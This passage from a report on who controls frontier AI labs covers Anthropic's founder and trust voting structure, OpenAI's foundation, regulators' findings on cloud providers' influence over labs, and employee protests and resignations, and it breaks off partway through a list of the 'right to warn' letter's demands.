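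Amazon cannot vote its class N shares, but they would generally convert to voting class A shares if it sold them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders would still hold a majority of the votes, because class F carries 50.1% of them however many class A shares exist.

Delaware law gives even non-voting shareholders a vote on charter changes that would harm the specific rights of their class. Courts read this narrowly. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap had no right to vote on a change that shielded officers from some lawsuits. Amazon could probably use the exception to defend class N's right to convert, but not to influence who runs Anthropic.

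### What happens when founders leave

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to cast the class F votes, so any four of them can control the general vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the class F votes split in the same proportions as the class A votes. A 3–3 tie among six founders would therefore leave the decision to class A shareholders.

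The founders need very little stock to keep this power. According to Lichtenberg, each can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. Four founders who did so would own about 0.15% of the company between them and could still decide every general vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them well above the minimum.

Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. A founder loses membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to a Reuters article on a draft of the prospectus, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Reuters wrote that the count includes the founders' "successors". If founders can name successors who count fully toward the three, class F could outlast all seven founders.

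Founders who leave for a competitor cannot take their part of the class F vote with them. If four resigned together, the other three would still control general votes. This gives founders who care about how Anthropic is run more reason to stay, but Anthropic would still lose the work of any who left. If the board dismissed a founder without cause, that founder would presumably stay in the LLC, so directors probably couldn't end the founders' voting control by firing them.

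If only three founders remained, any two could direct the class F votes, and those two might be the Amodei siblings. But the third could end the arrangement for everyone by quitting, so a founder who kept losing votes 2–1 would have a credible threat against the other two, which a single founder among seven does not have.

Commentators disagree about who would gain from the end of class F. Vonk writes that the founders' extra votes would pass to ordinary shareholders, while Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic. Both are partly right, because class A shareholders would decide general votes, including the election of three directors, while the trust would still elect the other four. Shareholders would also have to wait for some of those elections. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third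 of the seats would come up for election each year.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has had the right to elect a majority of the board since February 2026, though Zinner notes that one of its four seats requires additional approval. Its trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In late October the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

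Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the trustees cannot manage the company or set its strategy. They can only advise, and choose directors who will supervise the managers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The known way to do this is indirect. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to object, or replace those directors.

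The trust has not always used its power to elect directors. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left six directors, three of whom the trust had elected. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so by leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave him the deciding vote if the board split evenly.

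The founders have some access to the trust's work but no known veto over new trustees. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before they appoint a new trustee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to keep executives off this committee. Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, due to the trust's power over the board.

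### Who can overrule the trust

The provision that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" let a large majority of shareholders change Anthropic's trust before the listing. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. But the writer loops found no such provision in the September 2026 charter, which allowed class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several shareholder classes agreed. The writer presumed that the provision was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

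Rijo reported that Anthropic published the trust agreement in October as an exhibit to its prospectus. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. If he is right, some version of the override remains, but it now depends mainly on insiders, and outside investors could no longer use it against the founders' wishes.

An important use of class E may be to give employees a vote on changes to the trust. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes the scope of class E only as "certain limited matters", and Popular AI calls them "specified protections", without identifying them. Mowshowitz's summary suggests that they include changes to the trust. If so, class E restrains the founders too, because they would need employees' support to weaken the trust. But his remark could instead refer to the ordinary class A shares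 that employees own, in which case staff with more stock would have more influence.

Employees lose their class E stock if they join a competitor, so, like the founders, they have a formal say only while they stay. For example, a researcher who resigns in protest and joins OpenAI can no longer vote on the issue they resigned over.

Amazon and Google probably do not count towards an override, since class N stock has no vote on general matters. If they did count, and changing the trust required a hypothetical 75% of all stock, no change could pass without the consent of at least one of them, because together they own 28%. The founders might then have to offer one of these suppliers something in return for its consent.

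Suppliers may still have a limited right to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that groups of shareholders could enforce it if they had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. "Equity" normally includes non-voting stock, so a supplier might have been able to sue if the trustees broke the trust's rules, but this would not have let it change those rules.

### OpenAI's foundation

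The OpenAI Foundation chooses every director of the company, so it has more power over OpenAI's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached further conditions when they allowed the recapitalisation in October 2025. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model.

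In practice, the foundation was barely separate from the company it controlled. When the new structure began, all of the company's directors also sat on the foundation's board. The only foundation director who did not sit on the company's board was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The power to dismiss the company's directors was therefore held mostly by those same directors. Under Delaware's conditions, the foundation had a year to find a second director who did not also serve on the company's board.

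Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its 22.5% of OpenAI is worth about $192 billion at the company's last valuation, and that stake will pay for the foundation's charitable work. A supplier that could lower OpenAI's value could therefore reduce the money available for that work. The foundation's directors might give in to the supplier in good faith, reasoning that the money would do more good than the decision they were defending.

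Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the board in July 2024, and it is unclear whether any of its contractual veto remains.

Microsoft's shares might still matter in a merger. Under Delaware's default rules, the board must approve a merger before holders of a majority of the voting stock agree to it. Unless OpenAI's charter changes this, the foundation could stop any merger through the board but could not complete one with its 22.5% alone, and Microsoft, staff and other investors could block it together.

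Employees and other investors hold 54% of OpenAI. Excluding the estimated stakes of SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon, staff and the remaining investors together hold about 31%. OpenAI has not announced anything like Anthropic's class E, so its employees have no known formal vote on the foundation's role.

### Which decisions come to a vote

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors | The board, which the foundation appoints |
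| Replacing directors | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | The foundation |
| Merging with another company | The board, then a general vote that the founders control | The board, then shareholders, unless the charter provides otherwise |
| Choosing a cloud provider | Managers and the board | Managers and the board |
| Releasing or delaying a model | Managers and the board | Managers and the board, though a foundation committee can stop a release |

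Shareholders do not normally vote on the decisions that interest suppliers most, such as where a lab buys compute and how quickly it releases models. Even if Amazon's shares carried full votes, it could affect these decisions only by helping to elect different directors. Contracts can give suppliers more direct influence, though Zinner notes that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

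Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more capital, but they have shown little sign of doing so. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its first proposed range of $70 to $78, although buyers knew they would have almost no influence. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Investors may become less tolerant if growth slows. The summary of The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars.

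Earlier investors gave up formal power as well. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, but the founders now control that seat. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked shareholders to approve the new structure. Nobody has published how they voted, but they evidently agreed. They had a strong reason to, since opposing the founders might have delayed the listing that would let them sell their shares.

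Anthropic's founders are unusual in having both formal power, because they can outvote other shareholders, and informal power, because they would be very hard to replace. The trustees have formal power but supply nothing the company needs to operate.

### Whether the labs guard against the right people

Anthropic's structure protects its directors from suppliers in some situations. Suppose Google wanted Anthropic to release a model that the directors thought unsafe. Google could not vote them out or find other shareholders who could. It also could not remove them by backing a takeover, because a merger would need both the board's approval and the founders' votes. The directors would still have to consider how much Google could hurt the company, but they could refuse without risking their own positions.

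Similar protection did not save OpenAI's directors in 2023, which fits the Harvard chapter's argument that the labs guard against shareholders even though superstakeholders are the greater danger. The evidence on suppliers only partly supports this argument. Non-voting shares don't stop a supplier from delivering chips late, but they do stop it from combining that threat with votes.

The argument is stronger against Anthropic's treatment of its own insiders. The company's structure gives formal power to the founders and perhaps some to employees, and both groups fit the chapter's description of superstakeholders. Each founder's class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock weakens their financial motive, but it leaves each of them with about $4 billion at that price.

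Anthropic may have had a sensible reason for this. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff objected, the founders and employees could try to overrule the trust legally, assuming Mowshowitz has read the rules correctly. They would not need to threaten, as OpenAI's staff did, to move to a competitor. The company might avoid several days of chaos, and some of its best researchers would be less likely to leave.

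The trustees would be weakest when they disagreed with the people they are supposed to supervise. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial interests and the mission conflict. The founders and the trust can both say no to suppliers and outside shareholders, but only the trust's directors can say no to the founders, and they would need much of the staff to accept their decision.

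## What competition authorities found about control

Competition authorities can order companies to hand over contracts, emails and board papers, so they can see more than investors do. From 2023, authorities in several countries looked into whether cloud providers controlled the labs they had invested in. They kept much of what they read confidential, so the public knows their conclusions but few of the examples behind them.

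### The American study

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers from companies it does not suspect of breaking the law. FTC staff asked for the contracts, the reasons for each deal, and documents showing how far the companies influenced each other's decisions about products, prices and staff. The answers ran to September 2024, and in January 2025 the staff published their report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

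The cloud providers received equity and, in several cases, a share of the lab's revenue. Some companies recognised that a provider might buy its lab outright, although others were less keen on this. At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult or advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Providers differed in how much they used these rights.

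A "parity" clause in at least one contract limited a lab's decisions more directly. The lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly. It therefore could not release a new model before its partner's cloud had it, or attract customers to its own service with a much better version. Under such a clause, a provider that is slow to prepare for a launch can delay it, even without a vote.

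The labs also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic's reported commitments at the time were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google, a small fraction of the minimums in its 2026 contracts. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One provider had said publicly that separate teams decided on the two. The documents make that harder to believe, but they don't prove that the investment got the provider better terms.

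One provider wrote that building capacity for its lab carried little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab could not pay. The provider would therefore have less to lose from a dispute than the lab would, at least while chips were scarce.

Providers learned a great deal about the labs. One saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could work inside the other's teams. FTC staff worried mainly that providers would use this knowledge to build competing products. Knowing a lab's revenue and future needs could also help providers negotiate, because they could judge how long the lab could hold out for a better price.

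The study also gives a rare clue to how long changing cloud provider takes. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019. A change to its public code labelled "move to azure" dates from December 2020, and FTC staff inferred that the move was still under way after 17 months. But the code belonged to an older model, and OpenAI may have moved its most important systems much sooner.

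To protect trade secrets, the FTC removed names and blacked out many passages in the study, so readers often cannot tell which provider had a particular right or whether the others had it too. The staff made no legal finding about control or harm to competition.

The FTC's commissioners agreed to publish the report but disagreed about its fifth chapter, on possible effects to watch. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry, and advised readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The staff had partly anticipated this objection by writing that the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

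In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared Ferguson's concerns but thought the report left "no doubt" that the three providers played significant roles in shaping AI products. She also wanted future studies to check whether contracts between these companies restricted free speech. Neither commissioner disputed the staff's description of the contracts. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later, and Squire Patton Boggs read the two statements as a guide to future enforcement.

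### Three levels of control in British law

The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger only if one business gains some control over another, so it had to decide whether the cloud providers had such control over the AI labs. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains the three levels of control that British law recognises.

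| Level | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals |
| De facto control | Determine the company's policy in practice, without outright voting control |
| Legal control | Determine the company's policy through a controlling interest |

"Policy" here means how a company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and commercial aims. The law treats material influence as the lowest level of control, even though an investor with it cannot give orders. An investor can have material influence without ever having changed a decision, because the term refers to the ability to influence policy.

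The CMA considers loans and supply contracts as well as votes and board seats. For a lab, it asks whether an arrangement makes the lab so dependent on a supplier that the supplier can influence or control the lab's commercial policy. This reasoning resembles resource dependence theory. No sharp line separates a high degree of material influence from de facto control.

The CMA needs more than a finding of influence to review a deal. The investor must have gained a level of control it did not have before. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, a law firm's analysis, notes that a move from material influence to de facto control counts, as does a first acquisition. The company receiving the investment must also have enough turnover in the UK, or the two businesses together must account for at least 25% of the supply of some product there. The CMA must normally act within four months of the deal or of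 the main facts becoming known. It considers whether a deal would substantially reduce competition only after the deal passes these tests.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023, about two weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI. It suspected that the crisis had raised Microsoft's level of control. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree" of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, so there was no merger to review.

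Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. If Microsoft had gained its influence then, the deadline for reviewing that step had passed long ago, and the CMA could act only if it found that Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. The CMA had not investigated in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. It also declined to investigate after Microsoft sent it a note about the new agreement in February 2023, because it thought Microsoft's influence was unchanged.

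OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used these possible levers. The CMA removed the details before publication. By then OpenAI wanted more freedom to buy compute elsewhere, and a complaint to a regulator might have helped it negotiate with Microsoft. However, the CMA also read both companies' internal documents, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

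The CMA concluded from those documents that Microsoft had used its position as the largest investor to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft did this with few formal rights. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right. In a footnote, the CMA recorded OpenAI's complaint that Microsoft had an incentive to use a right over the planned restructuring to gain influence on other matters. The CMA redacted the name of the right, but it was probably the veto that became public in *Musk v. Altman*. The CMA thought that the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence.

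OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft's money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, including large sums from other investors, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. The nonprofit's board had also grown from four members to ten, and Microsoft had given up its observer seat. The FTC cites a Reuters report that Microsoft gave up the seat to avoid antitrust scrutiny. If that is right, regulators' attention reduced Microsoft's access to the board.

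Compute gave Microsoft another way to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct as exclusive supplier had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. It redacted its description of this conduct. The January 2025 amendment loosened Microsoft's exclusivity six weeks before the decision. The CMA saw important limits to this change but gave it a good deal of weight, writing that it relied "particularly" on recent developments that reduced OpenAI's need for Microsoft's compute. The case may have been close, but the CMA did not say what it would have decided under the old contract.

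The CMA also gave the only official judgment of Microsoft's part in the 2023 crisis, calling it "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Concern about Microsoft had not prompted the board to remove Altman, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors afterwards. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also credited Altman, the executives and the staff who threatened to leave. It found that Microsoft had commented on the new board through Altman but did not have the final say. The text messages that emerged later in court fit this account.

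The last source of influence was Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product alone, using OpenAI's API. Microsoft may have changed OpenAI's decision, but the public version of the ruling does not explain why the plan failed.

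Other examples pointed to OpenAI's independence. Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple. OpenAI also developed its models independently and, according to Microsoft, launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's existing business customers. This evidence, along with OpenAI's new investors and suppliers, convinced the CMA that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not determine it.

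### Anthropic, Mistral and their investors

In April 2024 the CMA announced that it was looking at three more deals: Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, and Microsoft's hiring of staff from the start-up Inflection (City AM, *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI partnership after merger ruling*). The CMA added Google's partnership with Anthropic in July.

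The Mistral case was the simplest. Microsoft had invested only €15 million, a very small part of Mistral's value. The CMA considered whether compute purchases, sales through Microsoft's cloud or the prospect of further collaboration might make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. In May 2024 the CMA decided that none of these gave Microsoft material influence over Mistral.

Amazon had more substantial rights over Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon could consult with Anthropic on significant business issues and advise it. Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, giving Amazon time to make a counteroffer. This could discourage rival bidders, who would risk spending months on an offer only for Amazon to beat it. Amazon's partnership is probably among those the FTC described without naming, since the consultation rights are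 so similar.

CCIA (2024), a submission from a technology trade group whose members include Amazon, argued that Amazon could not materially influence Anthropic because it had only a minority stake, Anthropic remained a separate company and the deal was not exclusive. Only the last point is strong, because a lab that can buy compute elsewhere is less dependent on Amazon. The first two carry little weight because British law does not require a majority stake or a full takeover for a company to have material influence.

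The CMA found in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too low for a review, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The turnover threshold was £70 million, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annual worldwide revenue by late 2026. Anthropic would almost certainly exceed that threshold now, but the CMA would still need to show that Amazon had recently gained a higher level of control.

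The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) lasted less than four weeks. It ended on 19 November 2024, when the CMA found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic and that the partnership did not qualify for review. The finding favours Google, but the partnership was much smaller then. Google had reportedly invested about $2.55 billion, less than a tenth of its total after the listing, and the CMA could not have considered the conditions in Google's later contracts.

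### When hiring a team counts as a merger

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several people from Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. The CMA understood that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring, but it did not buy the company.

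Microsoft argued that this was ordinary recruitment and that it had acquired only some parts of a business. Each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and could sell both as it wished. The former Inflection employees were now working on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected this argument. British merger law covers the acquisition of an "enterprise", which it defines as all or part of a business's activities. In a 2015 case about the remains of a failed ferry company, the Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets". A buyer acquires an enterprise if it gets more than it could by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market, and the extra value comes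 from those assets having worked together before.

AI technology soon becomes outdated unless people keep developing it, so the CMA considered the development team the core of the business. Microsoft had hired colleagues with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working". They continued at least part of Inflection's work on consumer products under Microsoft's name. The CMA thought the team and its knowledge would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence. The separate job offers did not matter because the core of the team had still moved.

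It then cleared the deal because losing Inflection as an independent competitor would make little difference. Pi had few users in the UK, and competitors could easily copy its main attraction, a more emotionally intelligent style of conversation.

Competition lawyer Ronan Scanlan objected that the ruling could force "a vast number of companies" to check whether their recruitment counted as a merger, as reported in Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA’s Decision*. He also thought a quicker review could have reached the same result. The Supreme Court's test partly addresses the first objection, since hiring ten engineers from ten different employers doesn't give a company an existing team. But the CMA sets no number or proportion of staff at which recruitment becomes a merger, so companies that hire most of a small team will have to guess whether that counts.

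If Microsoft had hired most of OpenAI's 770 employees ten months before the ruling, the CMA could have used the same reasoning to treat the move as the acquisition of a business, and one with a far larger share of the UK market than Inflection. A lab's staff might find a similar offer less reassuring now, because they could expect a long investigation. But the CMA can review a deal after it has happened, so the law would not necessarily stop them from starting work.

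Other large companies have made similar deals. The FTC lists Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI and Amazon's 2024 deal with Adept. In each, the larger company licensed the start-up's technology and hired its leading people.

### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. EU merger law covers an investment only if it gives the investor "decisive influence", a higher standard than the UK's "material influence". In June, the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. The Commission then used other competition rules to ask about the exclusivity clauses in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

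The European Commission agreed with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection amounted to a merger. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal because Inflection's European sales were too small for an ordinary EU review. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in another case that the Commission could not accept requests from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. The seven then withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

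Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review deals that give an investor "competitively significant influence", a standard closer to the British one. In November 2023 it said that Microsoft had probably gained such influence over OpenAI in 2019. It could not review that investment because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany at the time, but it warned that it might be able to review a future increase in Microsoft's influence. A year later it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team was in principle a merger, but it again could not review the deal because Inflection had hardly operated in Germany.

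### Why "no merger" does not mean "no influence"

Headlines about these cases often reported that regulators had cleared the partnerships. The CMA's actual conclusions were more varied.

| Deal | Decision | Conclusion about influence | Why the CMA took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | There was no merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft controlled part of Inflection's former business | Inflection was a weak competitor |
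| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | There was no merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence | Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not risen a level |

Merger law applies to changes in control, so an investor that has had great influence for years can be safer from review than one that has just acquired a little. But long-standing influence can help bring the investor's other deals under review. In the Inflection case, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, therefore had a combined 60–70% of UK visits to AI chatbots, although Pi's share was at most 5%. Without ChatGPT, the combined share might well have been below the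 25% needed for a review. Six months later, the CMA found that Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was not itself a merger.

Joel Bamford, who runs the CMA's merger work, warned that the OpenAI ruling was only about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA had not examined whether the partnership harmed competition.

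National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports a complaint from Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove. She said the CMA had taken more than a year, only to drop the case a few weeks after a former Amazon executive became its chair. The CMA attributed the delay to the partnership's complexity and the companies' repeated changes to it. The January 2025 contract change supports that explanation, and nobody has produced evidence that the new chair affected the decision. But the delay helped Microsoft, because the CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025 rather than as it had been during the crisis.

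Later inquiries have focused on the cloud market rather than individual partnerships. In July 2025 a CMA panel found that competition in cloud services was not working well, and recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That November the European Commission began investigating whether their cloud services should be subject to stricter duties under the Digital Markets Act. Neither inquiry requires proof that a provider controls a lab, but rules that made it cheaper to switch cloud providers could reduce a provider's leverage over a lab by giving the lab better alternatives.

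## What staff departures, protests and pay show

Regulators looked mainly at investors and treated staff as something a larger company might acquire. OpenAI's staff had already overturned a board decision in November 2023, when almost all of them threatened to leave. Nothing on that scale has happened since, but smaller groups of staff at several labs have challenged their employers over safety, secrecy and military work, with mixed results.

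| Case | What staff or former staff wanted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | An end to military work on drone footage | Did not renew the contract |
| Departures that founded Anthropic, 2020–21 | More weight on safety, though they made no public demand | No known change |
| Exits of OpenAI safety researchers, 2024 | More compute and attention for safety research | Disbanded the main team |
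| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Freedom to criticise without losing equity | Gave up the terms |
| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Protected ways to report risks | Made no commitment in reply |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Continued control by the nonprofit | Kept the nonprofit in control |
| Military use, OpenAI, 2026 | A refusal of mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Signed a contract, then promised to renegotiate parts |
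| Military use, Google, 2026 | A refusal of all classified work | Signed a contract and defended it |

### Decisions that changed

Former staff had their clearest win over OpenAI's exit agreements. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, OpenAI asked him to sign a promise not to criticise the company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said that if he refused, he would lose the equity he had already earned within 60 days. He refused, although the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

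The news site Vox published the documents in May, and OpenAI promised within days to change its policy. Kokotajlo welcomed this but noted that the company had acted only under public pressure, and that leaders who had approved the terms said they had not known about them. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had only said it did not "intend to enforce" the old agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. Kokotajlo had already left and could not withhold his work, so his leverage came from embarrassing a company that was still trying to recruit researchers, and OpenAI gave up very little by giving way.

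Former employees also opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the company. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit their objections in Musk's lawsuit, and others joined an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. On 5 May, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The former employees could describe how OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit them, but only the attorneys general could block the plan. Musk and several charities also objected, so the former employees were probably one influence among several.

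The dispute over military use began in February 2026, when the defence department pressed Google and OpenAI for the permissions that Anthropic had refused. Staff at both companies signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse too. The Decoder reported nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 in total, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand. Almost 400 of the first 450 signatories worked at Google, so little more than 1% of OpenAI's staff had signed by then.

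OpenAI nevertheless agreed to let the military use its models for "all lawful" purposes. At least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but that unpublished clauses might undermine this. The staff got part of what they wanted, but the boycott may have worried Altman more than a letter signed by so few of his employees.

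### Decisions that did not change

Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025.

In April 2026 more than 560 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work entirely, because staff could not see how the military would use their models. The signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google signed the contract anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, equal to about 0.5%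 of the workforce at Google's parent company. The 2018 petition gathered several times as many when the company was about half the size.

Nolan heard several explanations from current and former employees. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had made staff less secure, and some had not heard about the contract or the letter. Refusing had also become riskier for the company, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the defence department had just punished Anthropic for rejecting them. A promise that DeepMind's founders had obtained from Google did not help. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis had sold the company to Google in 2014 on condition that nothing like this would happen.

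Several people then resigned. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the engineer, Sofia Liguori, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, used sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Google is not known to have changed the contract in response to either resignation. Replacing a single engineer like Liguori, who worked on electricity grids, does not cost Google much.

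Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 because they wanted a lab that put safety first. Dario Amodei later said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust. OpenAI is not known to have changed any decision to persuade them to stay. Their departure greatly affected the industry by creating one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, but that competition may have made OpenAI less cautious.

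The safety researchers who left in 2024 had even less effect on OpenAI's decisions. In 2023 the company had promised a fifth of its computing capacity to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, says OpenAI used the promise to recruit many of them and then broke it. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it within days. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Leike and several others joined Anthropic. The departures fit Hirschman's worry about easy exit, because the people most likely to object inside OpenAI were the first to leave.

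In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "right to warn" letter. They asked labs to do four things:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
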